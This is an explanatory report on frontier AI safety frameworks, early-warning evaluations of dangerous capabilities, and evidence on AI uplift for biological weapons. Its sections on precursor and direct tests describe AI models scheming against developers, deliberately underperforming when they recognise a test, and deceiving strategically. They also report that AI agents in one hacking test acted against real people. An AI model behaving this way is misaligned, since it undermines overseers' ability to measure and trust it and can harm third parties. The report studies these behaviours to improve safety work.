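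In April 2025, OpenAI simplified its framework, reducing it to two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open up new ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The company said it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to other company rules (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

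*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond at the Critical level. This mattered in August 2026, when the company found that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking, which it confirmed in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company put its largest training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. OpenAI therefore spent some of its response time deciding how to respond. The Financial Times had meanwhile reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company disputes this and says the team remains.

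Google DeepMind's framework covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four risk areas they looked for. They marked it down for relying on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which leave outsiders unsure what the company will do.

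### Legal duties

Until recently a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own precautions but gives government ways to check their claims. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

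In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code asks them to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, describe the safeguards each level would need, and estimate when they will pass the next one. These estimates come close to a stated lead time, and officials could later check how accurate they were.

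The laws have already affected what companies write. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. The document includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the European code. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

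### Precision or judgement

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on specifying how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

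These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also involve judgement. Another group, AI Lab Watch, considered more than the frameworks and so gave Meta 5%, where Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. The Anthropic score is for the 2025 version of its policy. The reviewers' most telling example, which doesn't depend on scores, is that the AI company xAI put specific thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

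Anthropic gives the fullest defence of relying on judgement. It says that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early, and that a detailed list of safeguards goes out of date before it is needed. A strict timetable can also lead to rushed tests that underestimate a model's capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too soon and leave society exposed if they wait.

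These are good reasons to let testers replace a test that has stopped working, but weaker reasons to drop the buffer. Aircraft engineers who do not know how fast a crack will grow plan for the shortest likely time. Likewise, a developer unsure how much notice it needs should leave a larger buffer. The immaturity of testing also does not explain why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic attributes that decision mainly to competition and the lack of government action.

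Relying on judgement also makes it harder for people to act on a danger without looking frightened. Grace argued for building alarms because people could then follow a rule agreed in a calm moment. When a policy calls for an overall assessment instead, someone in the company has to argue that a particular model is too dangerous, usually while colleagues are waiting to release it.

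## Whether early tests predict later AI capabilities

AI companies use tests of their current models to guess what the next ones will do, whether they follow a fixed rule or their own judgement. Formal arguments for a model's safety often assume that testers will see precursor capabilities before dangerous ones, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

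Fermi could forecast when his reactor would go critical because he knew how the neutron readings should change as it grew. AI testers usually choose a precursor ability to test because it seems necessary for the dangerous one, which is a much weaker basis for a forecast.

### How weak tests delay a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how far a set of tests is likely to lag behind the danger. Their model has four ingredients:

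- the level of danger, *y*, a single scale on which they rank every test by the severity of what it can detect;
- the AI system's true level, *y*ₜ, which rises over time and which testers cannot observe;
- the test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), which is high where good tests cover a level of danger and low where they do not;
- the testers' estimate, *ŷ*, which is the highest level at which any test has detected the ability.

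A test aimed above the system's true level always comes back negative, so the model has no false alarms. A test aimed below that level may or may not detect the ability. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is then:

P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrating from *y* to *y*ₜ

If the sensitivity is *k* everywhere, then once a system is *x* units past a threshold, the chance that testers have not noticed is e^(−*kx*). On average, their estimate falls about 1/*k* short of the truth.

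Bova and colleagues worked through examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and the danger rising by one unit per step. Their results match a sensitivity of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones:

| Testing | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
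| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the testing is worse, because the average includes only the crossings that testers eventually notice. When there are few tests at higher levels, testers tend to notice a crossing early or not at all. A team that judged itself by how promptly it raised past alarms could therefore appear to improve while its testing was getting worse.

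Testing can also start too late. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing effort to levels above 6, the average delay grew by about one step, and the testers' estimate was far too low when the system reached the threshold. When they instead put the threshold above the level where testing tails off, the chance that testers would never notice the crossing rose above 80%.

The same formula shows how much an alert threshold helps. If a developer sets the threshold one unit below the dangerous level, the chance that the system becomes dangerous before anyone notices it has passed the threshold is 61% with weak tests and 14% with strong tests. A buffer of two units reduces these figures to 37% and 2%. The chance depends only on the product of test sensitivity and buffer size, so a developer whose tests are a quarter as sensitive needs a buffer four times as large. *Singapore Consensus*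 (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, likewise says that better measurement, which it describes as an open area of research, would reduce the need for large safety margins.

Bova and colleagues expect competition to weaken tests where they matter most. In their simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back under commercial pressure. The estimates stay accurate for a while but fall badly behind just past the threshold, when people may already think they understand the danger. They recommend splitting a testing budget between abilities near the current level and more severe ones. They also recommend starting early, because a late start means building more tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

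Nobody can yet use this model to calculate how late a real warning will be. Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any existing test, and they say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests produce false alarms, and the worst dangers may come from a combination of abilities that cannot be measured on one scale.

### A back-test on 22 models

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare check of whether real precursor tests worked. The tests concerned *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. Apollo designed two sets of precursor tests in May 2024 and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. It published tests of scheming itself in December 2024 and compared the results in July 2025.

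One set of precursor tests measured whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter blocks the word. The model must notice the filter and change its settings. The other set measured whether a model could keep track of what someone else knows. In one task, it has to use a doctor's email to order supplies for a party that will reveal a baby's sex, without letting the parent find out first. In the scheming tests, the model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. The testers watch whether the model deceives or undermines the developers or users.

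Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints in the harder versions. Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded how often each model succeeded.

Apollo first compared both kinds of test with a published index of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and only the precursor correlation was statistically significant. A linear relationship with general ability therefore accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores (the squares of the correlations). The precursor tests seem to have measured mostly general ability, while most of the differences in scheming seem to have come from something else.

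Apollo then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when a model scores at least 0.3 on the precursor tests, and a model counts as dangerous if it scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests. A model that scores 0.2 on the precursor tests and 0.4 on the scheming tests is a miss, because it counts as dangerous but doesn't set off the alarm. A model that scores 0.6 on the precursor tests and 0 on the scheming tests is a false alarm.

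Apollo tried 100 such pairs at each level of difficulty. Some had few misses, but often only because the threshold for scheming was so high (0.85, for instance) that the result was almost meaningless. Many of the more useful pairs had misses. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

It gave less weight to false alarms, which is reasonable. A model that passes the precursor test but does not scheme might be a false alarm or the early sign that testers want, and they could only tell which from later models.

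The easy precursor tests helped somewhat to predict results on the easy scheming tests, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. A precursor should appear first, so models should score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions but not on the hard ones. Apollo thinks it designed the hard versions badly, because they depended on a single unexpected insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often did not check whether a filter was changing their words, so they scored zero.

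Apollo called the work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests. It also pointed out that its scheming tests measure a mix of ability and inclination, so a model that is able to scheme could score low because it did not try. The poor predictions may therefore be partly due to the scheming tests rather than the precursor tests. Both kinds of test are also artificial, and neither measures what a model would do in ordinary use.

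The result is still evidence against relying on precursors just because they seem sensible. Apollo's testers specialise in this subject, chose the precursors carefully and looked for thresholds with hindsight, which a developer setting a threshold in advance would not have.

### A precursor with a known mechanism

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the study of small transformers, had much better results with a precursor that researchers already understood. It forecast *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. Before a transformer can do this, it develops an internal component that tracks the preceding word or symbol, and the study used this component as the precursor.

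In the main experiment, 30 models learned an artificial language, and the precursor appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. A simpler method, tracking the model's error rate on its training text, was equally good at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both methods. But its median notice was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the ability as it appeared. A sign can therefore correlate strongly with a danger and still come too late to be useful.

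The precursor was less reliable when it had another use. In a second artificial language, tracking the preceding word helped with the main task, and the precursor appeared in all ten runs in which the researcher had made induction impossible to learn. Requiring both the precursor and a slight improvement in copying repeated text at the same time removed these false alarms.

The study gives practical reasons why nobody has yet established the method on frontier models. Nobody knows the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities. A company also usually trains a frontier model only once, so it can't measure the usual delay across similar runs or measure false alarms in runs where the ability was blocked. The delay also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the delay 2.27 times as long.

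Even if the method worked on a frontier model, it would give little notice. At the small models' ratio of 1.19, an ability that emerged on day 60 of a training run would show its first sign on about day 50. Ten days is long enough to pause the run but probably not long enough to develop new safeguards.

### Testing the dangerous ability directly

After its back-test, Apollo Research advised testers to build a precursor test only if they cannot directly measure the ability they care about. A direct test does not depend on a guess about which skills come first, and it is more persuasive. Mary Phuong, who worked on such tests at Google DeepMind, said in a talk that the company's tests were not yet "at threshold", meaning that a pass would not by itself justify drastic action. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) called for tests that would convince people outside the company.

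A direct test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but only after the model exists, which reduces lead time. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a test just before release may be too late. A negative result applies only to the model tested. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that people can only infer what future models will do from existing ones, and repeated scores of zero give them little evidence for doing so.

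A calculation shows how suddenly a direct test can change. Google DeepMind has built hacking challenges that simulate a whole attack in several stages. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model must succeed at every one, with the same chance each time:

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

The last column barely changes as the model improves from 30% to 50% at each stage. Testing the stages separately would show steady progress, but testers would have to assume they had chosen the stages that matter.

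Direct tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its testing. The pause was sensible, but it left a gap in the tests closest to the danger, where Bova and colleagues' model predicts that gaps do the most harm. A full direct test of a weapon that could kill large numbers of people would be too dangerous to run at all.

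Partial credit on a direct test may preserve some lead time without a separate precursor. Phuong described early work on measuring how much help a model needs to finish a task it cannot yet do alone. At a difficult step, a person picks the best of several options the model has produced. Choosing one of eight equally likely options supplies three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. The total number of bits for the task can fall gradually to zero as models improve, whereas a pass-or-fail result would change only once. If three successive models needed 12, 9 and 6 bits, a straight line through those scores would reach zero two models later.

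Such a trend line could still be wrong, but testers would be extrapolating progress on the dangerous task itself. A developer with enough money should probably use direct tests to decide when to act and graded tests to estimate how long it has. If it can afford only one, the choice depends on how quickly it can respond. Direct tests are enough if its safeguards are ready, but a developer that needs six months to build them needs the advance notice that graded tests can give.

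### Forecasts about Google DeepMind's tests

People can also forecast test results without a precursor. Phuong said that in late 2023 Google DeepMind asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when frontier models would reach certain critical levels of ability. For some levels, they answered 2025 or 2027. According to *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril* (Listwan, 2024), the forecasts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) covered hacking, *self-proliferation* (a model's ability to get resources and keep itself running without human help) and models' reasoning about themselves.

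| Forecast | Evidence from Google's models |
|---|---|
| More likely than not, AI solves all of Google DeepMind's hacking challenges by the end of 2025 | In mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard |
| More likely than not, AI does half the self-proliferation tasks by the end of 2025, and with over 75% probability by the end of 2026 | Google's 2025 safety summaries include no score |
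| More likely than not, AI does half the self-reasoning tasks in 2025 | In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 in a later, related set |

The hacking forecast is the easiest to check, using the scores in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but the result depends on which challenges the forecast covered. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of the 13 medium challenges, the only ones that were Google DeepMind's own, with half a year left before the forecast's deadline. If the forecast also covered the hard challenges, which came from an outside platform, Google's models were far from meeting it.

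Nobody can complete the comparison from Google's own results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company had retired the older hacking tests by November because they added little to a newer set. This was a reasonable use of testers' time, but it removed the measurement needed to check the forecast, which came due a month later.

The self-reasoning forecast looks too early for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 11 tasks, and its successor solved one more. But these tasks came from a 2025 paper and may be harder than those the forecasters saw. The forecasts were also about AI in general, so another company's model could have fulfilled them. For example, OpenAI's Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in 2026, while the most recent Gemini results here are from February 2026.

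In mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with hacking, and Google forecast that a new version might reach the critical level within a few months. The company started testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro was still between the two thresholds in November, and so was Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to Google documentation reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' policies. The alert therefore gave at least eight months' notice for Google's own models, more than the company had expected.

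That figure is harder to interpret because Google changed its definition of the critical level when it revised its framework in September 2025. The old definition was a reduction in the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. The new one is enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The new definition may well be better, but the alert and the later results no longer refer to the same danger. Back-testing an alert threshold requires the company to keep reporting results under the old definition for a while.

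### Weak elicitation

All these comparisons depend on test scores reflecting what a model can do, but weak elicitation often makes scores too low. Phuong said that Google DeepMind's scores rose by about 20% on most tests in the two or three months between two Gemini models. Her team then worked on elicitation and gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks, more than the new model had added.

A threshold can therefore appear safe only because testers were lazy or short of time, and an attacker may be more patient. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) addresses this by making two forecasts for each test, one assuming little elicitation effort and one assuming a lot. The high-effort forecast is the relevant one for safety. The method predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then predicts its test score from that rating.

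Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. Google DeepMind counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. If a model has a 2% chance on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

- 18% in 10 attempts
- 64% in 50 attempts
- 98% in 200 attempts

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge in its newer hacking tests, and the model solved 6 of the 12 hardest. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, but by then the company made between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty, and let the model search the web. Gemini 3 Pro was probably much better at hacking, but part of the increase may come from more thorough testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent procedures across models for this reason. However, if a developer never improves its methods for drawing out a model's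 abilities, its scores will be comparable but too low.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do worse on purpose. Bova and colleagues argue that a system that knows it is being tested has a reason to hide dangerous abilities if revealing them would interfere with its goals. They cite Apollo's December 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities, in which some models deliberately underperformed. Even when a model has no such intent, developers who repeatedly suppress dangerous-looking behaviour during training may make its dangerous abilities harder to detect.

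This kind of error is worse for an early warning than weak elicitation because it can grow as models become more capable. Once models can recognise a test, their scores might no longer reflect their true abilities. Scores plotted over time could then show the danger levelling off or falling while it was rising.

Google DeepMind tests for the necessary skills by measuring *situational awareness*, a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own situation. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. The company judged severe harm very unlikely, partly because the model solved only 3 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges.

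That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular, since a model that could recognise tests might also do badly on these ones deliberately. A low score on some tasks may also reflect the task's design more than the model's ability. At least one of Google's challenges resembles Apollo's email task, in which the model has to discover that its own words are being filtered. Apollo found that very capable models failed the hard version simply because they didn't check for a filter.

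### Tests that top out

A test is uninformative when models solve nearly all of it or almost none of it. Google DeepMind had both problems in mid-2025. Its easy and medium hacking challenges were too easy for Gemini 2.5 and its hard ones were too difficult, so all three sets gave little evidence of whether the new models were better than the old ones. Only the newer set, which tested separate skills such as finding information about a target, showed a clear improvement.

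A test's hardest tasks can also be easier than the dangerous work it is meant to measure. Google tests whether models can automate AI research using tasks that take a person several hours, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Google had set its alert threshold above human performance because real research takes longer and requires more background knowledge. This prevents an early false alarm, but Google then has to judge how high the threshold should be.

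Replacing tests that models have mastered is getting harder. Google said in 2025 that each new benchmark can cost more and take longer to build than the last, because fewer experts can write the questions. Question writers for one exam earned up to $5,000 for a single question, and the best models' scores on it rose from a few percent to much higher levels within months. If a test takes a year to build and models master it in six months, testers who only then start building the next one will have no useful test two-thirds of the time.

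Google DeepMind expected models to outgrow its 12 hardest hacking challenges, so it commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. The new challenges were ready when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the original 12, and the model solved none of the new ones from start to finish. Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

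## Warnings about AI and biological weapons, 2024–2026

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, so testers use safer substitutes, such as measuring the model's exam results or how much it helps beginners in a laboratory. Between 2024 and 2026, the results of these tests conflicted. When two companies announced in 2025 that they were each treating a model as dangerous in biology, both said they did not know whether it was.

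### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what was then the largest trial of its kind. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would show when a model warranted caution and further testing. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

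Each person had up to five hours for five research tasks. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. These were the average gains with GPT-4:

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

GPT-4 did not make the answers more original or save people time. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so the trial can't show whether their training or the model version explains their larger gain.

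OpenAI found none of these gains statistically significant after applying a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each result has to meet a 0.5% standard instead of the usual 5%. But OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction described in the footnote. He argued that it is meant for researchers searching through many unrelated results, whereas this trial had one obvious question. He was right, especially for a test meant to serve as a tripwire. OpenAI itself acknowledged that standard statistics guard against false alarms, although a missed danger could do far more harm.

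Some of his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did every task, so a group that happened to include better researchers could easily have done better on all five. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts would have reached it anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

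The research organisation RAND had run a similar trial, in which small groups wrote plans, and it announced that AI models did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results.

The tripwire's main defect was that nobody had decided what result should set it off. OpenAI used a score of 8 as a rough level of concern but admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Even if the gain of 0.88 points had been clearly statistically significant, the company would not have known what to do.

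OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had realised. Since bioterrorism is still rare, it reasoned that people were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and skill than by a lack of information. Sceptics made similar points. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* judged the evidence for the danger immature and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time.

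### A result that came five years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in experiments.

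Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then worked with the testing group SecureBio to check, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

Most evidence of how people read past warnings comes from letters and memories. Here, both the forecasts and the outcome are on record, and the forecasters did not know the outcome. They took the danger seriously, estimating that this sign would multiply the risk by five. But anyone relying on their dates would have planned for 2031.

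OpenAI still classed o3 below its High threshold, the level at which a model could help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. Both judgements can be right, because a model may beat virologists on a written test without being much use to a beginner. But if the experts chose the right warning sign, the danger had already increased while OpenAI was still preparing.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They estimated a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' parameters private and made the models hard to misuse, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. AI companies can take the first two measures themselves, but only governments can make screening a legal requirement.

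### The warnings of 2025

In February 2025, a trial suggested that a forthcoming Anthropic model could help terrorists make biological weapons, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling an investigation by TIME. Members of the testing team spent hours going over the data but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

When Anthropic launched the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later that month, it decided that the model did not need stricter safeguards but that its successors might. On 19 March, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. On 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

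OpenAI gave its first notice on 25 February, in the safety document for its deep research tool. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned the public more plainly on 18 June. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted the company's head of safety systems, who expected some of o3's successors to reach the High threshold. OpenAI gave no date, but on 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High.

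| Company and notice | Date of notice | Declaration and safeguards in force | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: future models may need stricter safeguards | Late February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic: "early warning" signs | 19 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 2.1 months |
| OpenAI: models "on the cusp" | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 4.7 months |
| OpenAI: coming models will reach High | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 month |

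Both companies started early enough to have safeguards ready on the day of the declaration, so by their own reckoning the margin was not negative. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on its safeguards even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require them. OpenAI had already put first versions of its safeguards on o3, which gave its staff practice in running them.

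Anthropic uses separate programs to screen questions and answers about weapons, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and has more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI trains its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, monitors conversations, blocks suspicious answers, and can suspend accounts.

The notice periods make the companies look somewhat better than they should. Each runs from a warning to a decision, and a company chooses when to release a model and what to call it. Nobody knows when a model became dangerous, so the periods cannot measure the time until then. If o3's score on the virology test was the sign that mattered, OpenAI declared the danger about three months late.

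The warning time was also less useful to outsiders than to the company. A company can switch on safeguards it has already built, but three to five months is very little time for a government to pass a law on screening DNA orders. In February OpenAI urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. Anyone who waited for the clearer warning in June had four weeks to prepare.

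### "Reached" and "not ruled out"

Neither company announced that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Its policy required the safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could show this for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so it released that model under the ordinary rules.

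OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) makes a similar argument. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that recent improvements each looked small but could together take a model past the threshold.

Its test results were indeed mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models. Even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%.
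- On questions about faults in laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On questions about practical know-how, it beat a score that 80% of PhD-level experts fail to beat, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
- On ten very hard questions chosen by SecureBio, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

GPT-4o would have crossed OpenAI's warning threshold in 2024 if the company had set it at the average human score on the virology questions, but no model would have crossed a threshold that required matching experts on laboratory procedures. OpenAI had to weigh the results against one another, and it chose to be cautious.

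This makes the declarations hard to score. "The model has reached the threshold" is a false alarm if the model isn't dangerous, but "We cannot rule it out" describes only what the testers know, so it can be true whether or not the model is dangerous. To find out how often models described this way turn out to be dangerous, someone would have to keep testing each one until the question was settled, and a company has little reason to do that once a stronger model has replaced it.

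It is easier to judge whether the precaution was sensible. If safeguards impose a burden *c* and would prevent a loss *L* from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the probability of danger is greater than *c*/*L*. If the loss would be 50 times the burden, the threshold is 2%. A company following this rule could put safeguards on dozens of harmless models and still be acting correctly. By this standard both decisions look right, because a biological attack could do enormous harm and the safeguards mainly inconvenience some legitimate researchers.

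But a company that issues a warning whenever it cannot rule out danger may never be able to stop issuing them. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 with almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence. The safeguards still protect people, but readers can no longer learn much about a particular model from the warning. Google DeepMind's alert threshold avoids some of this problem because the company can report that a model is close to being dangerous without having to decide whether it already is.

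### What happened in the laboratory

The High threshold is about helping novices, so the most relevant evidence comes from trials with novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest such trial. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

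Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result shows no benefit from AI but does not rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

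Other results suggested a modest benefit from AI. Most people succeeded at only one task, growing cells, which 69% managed with AI and 55% without. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

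Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. The models also frequently made mistakes on one of the harder tasks. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

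### Wrong in the other direction

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts for completing all three main tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
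| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the earlier survey, experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. This time the median forecaster expected AI to raise beginners' success rate from 12% to 27%, but the people with AI did no better than those without it. These errors went in opposite directions, so a consistent tendency to underestimate AI or exaggerate its dangers cannot explain both. The surveys asked about different things, and progress on the test did not carry over to the laboratory as people expected. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

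When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering the estimate a little was reasonable, but the trial was too small to justify lowering it much more.

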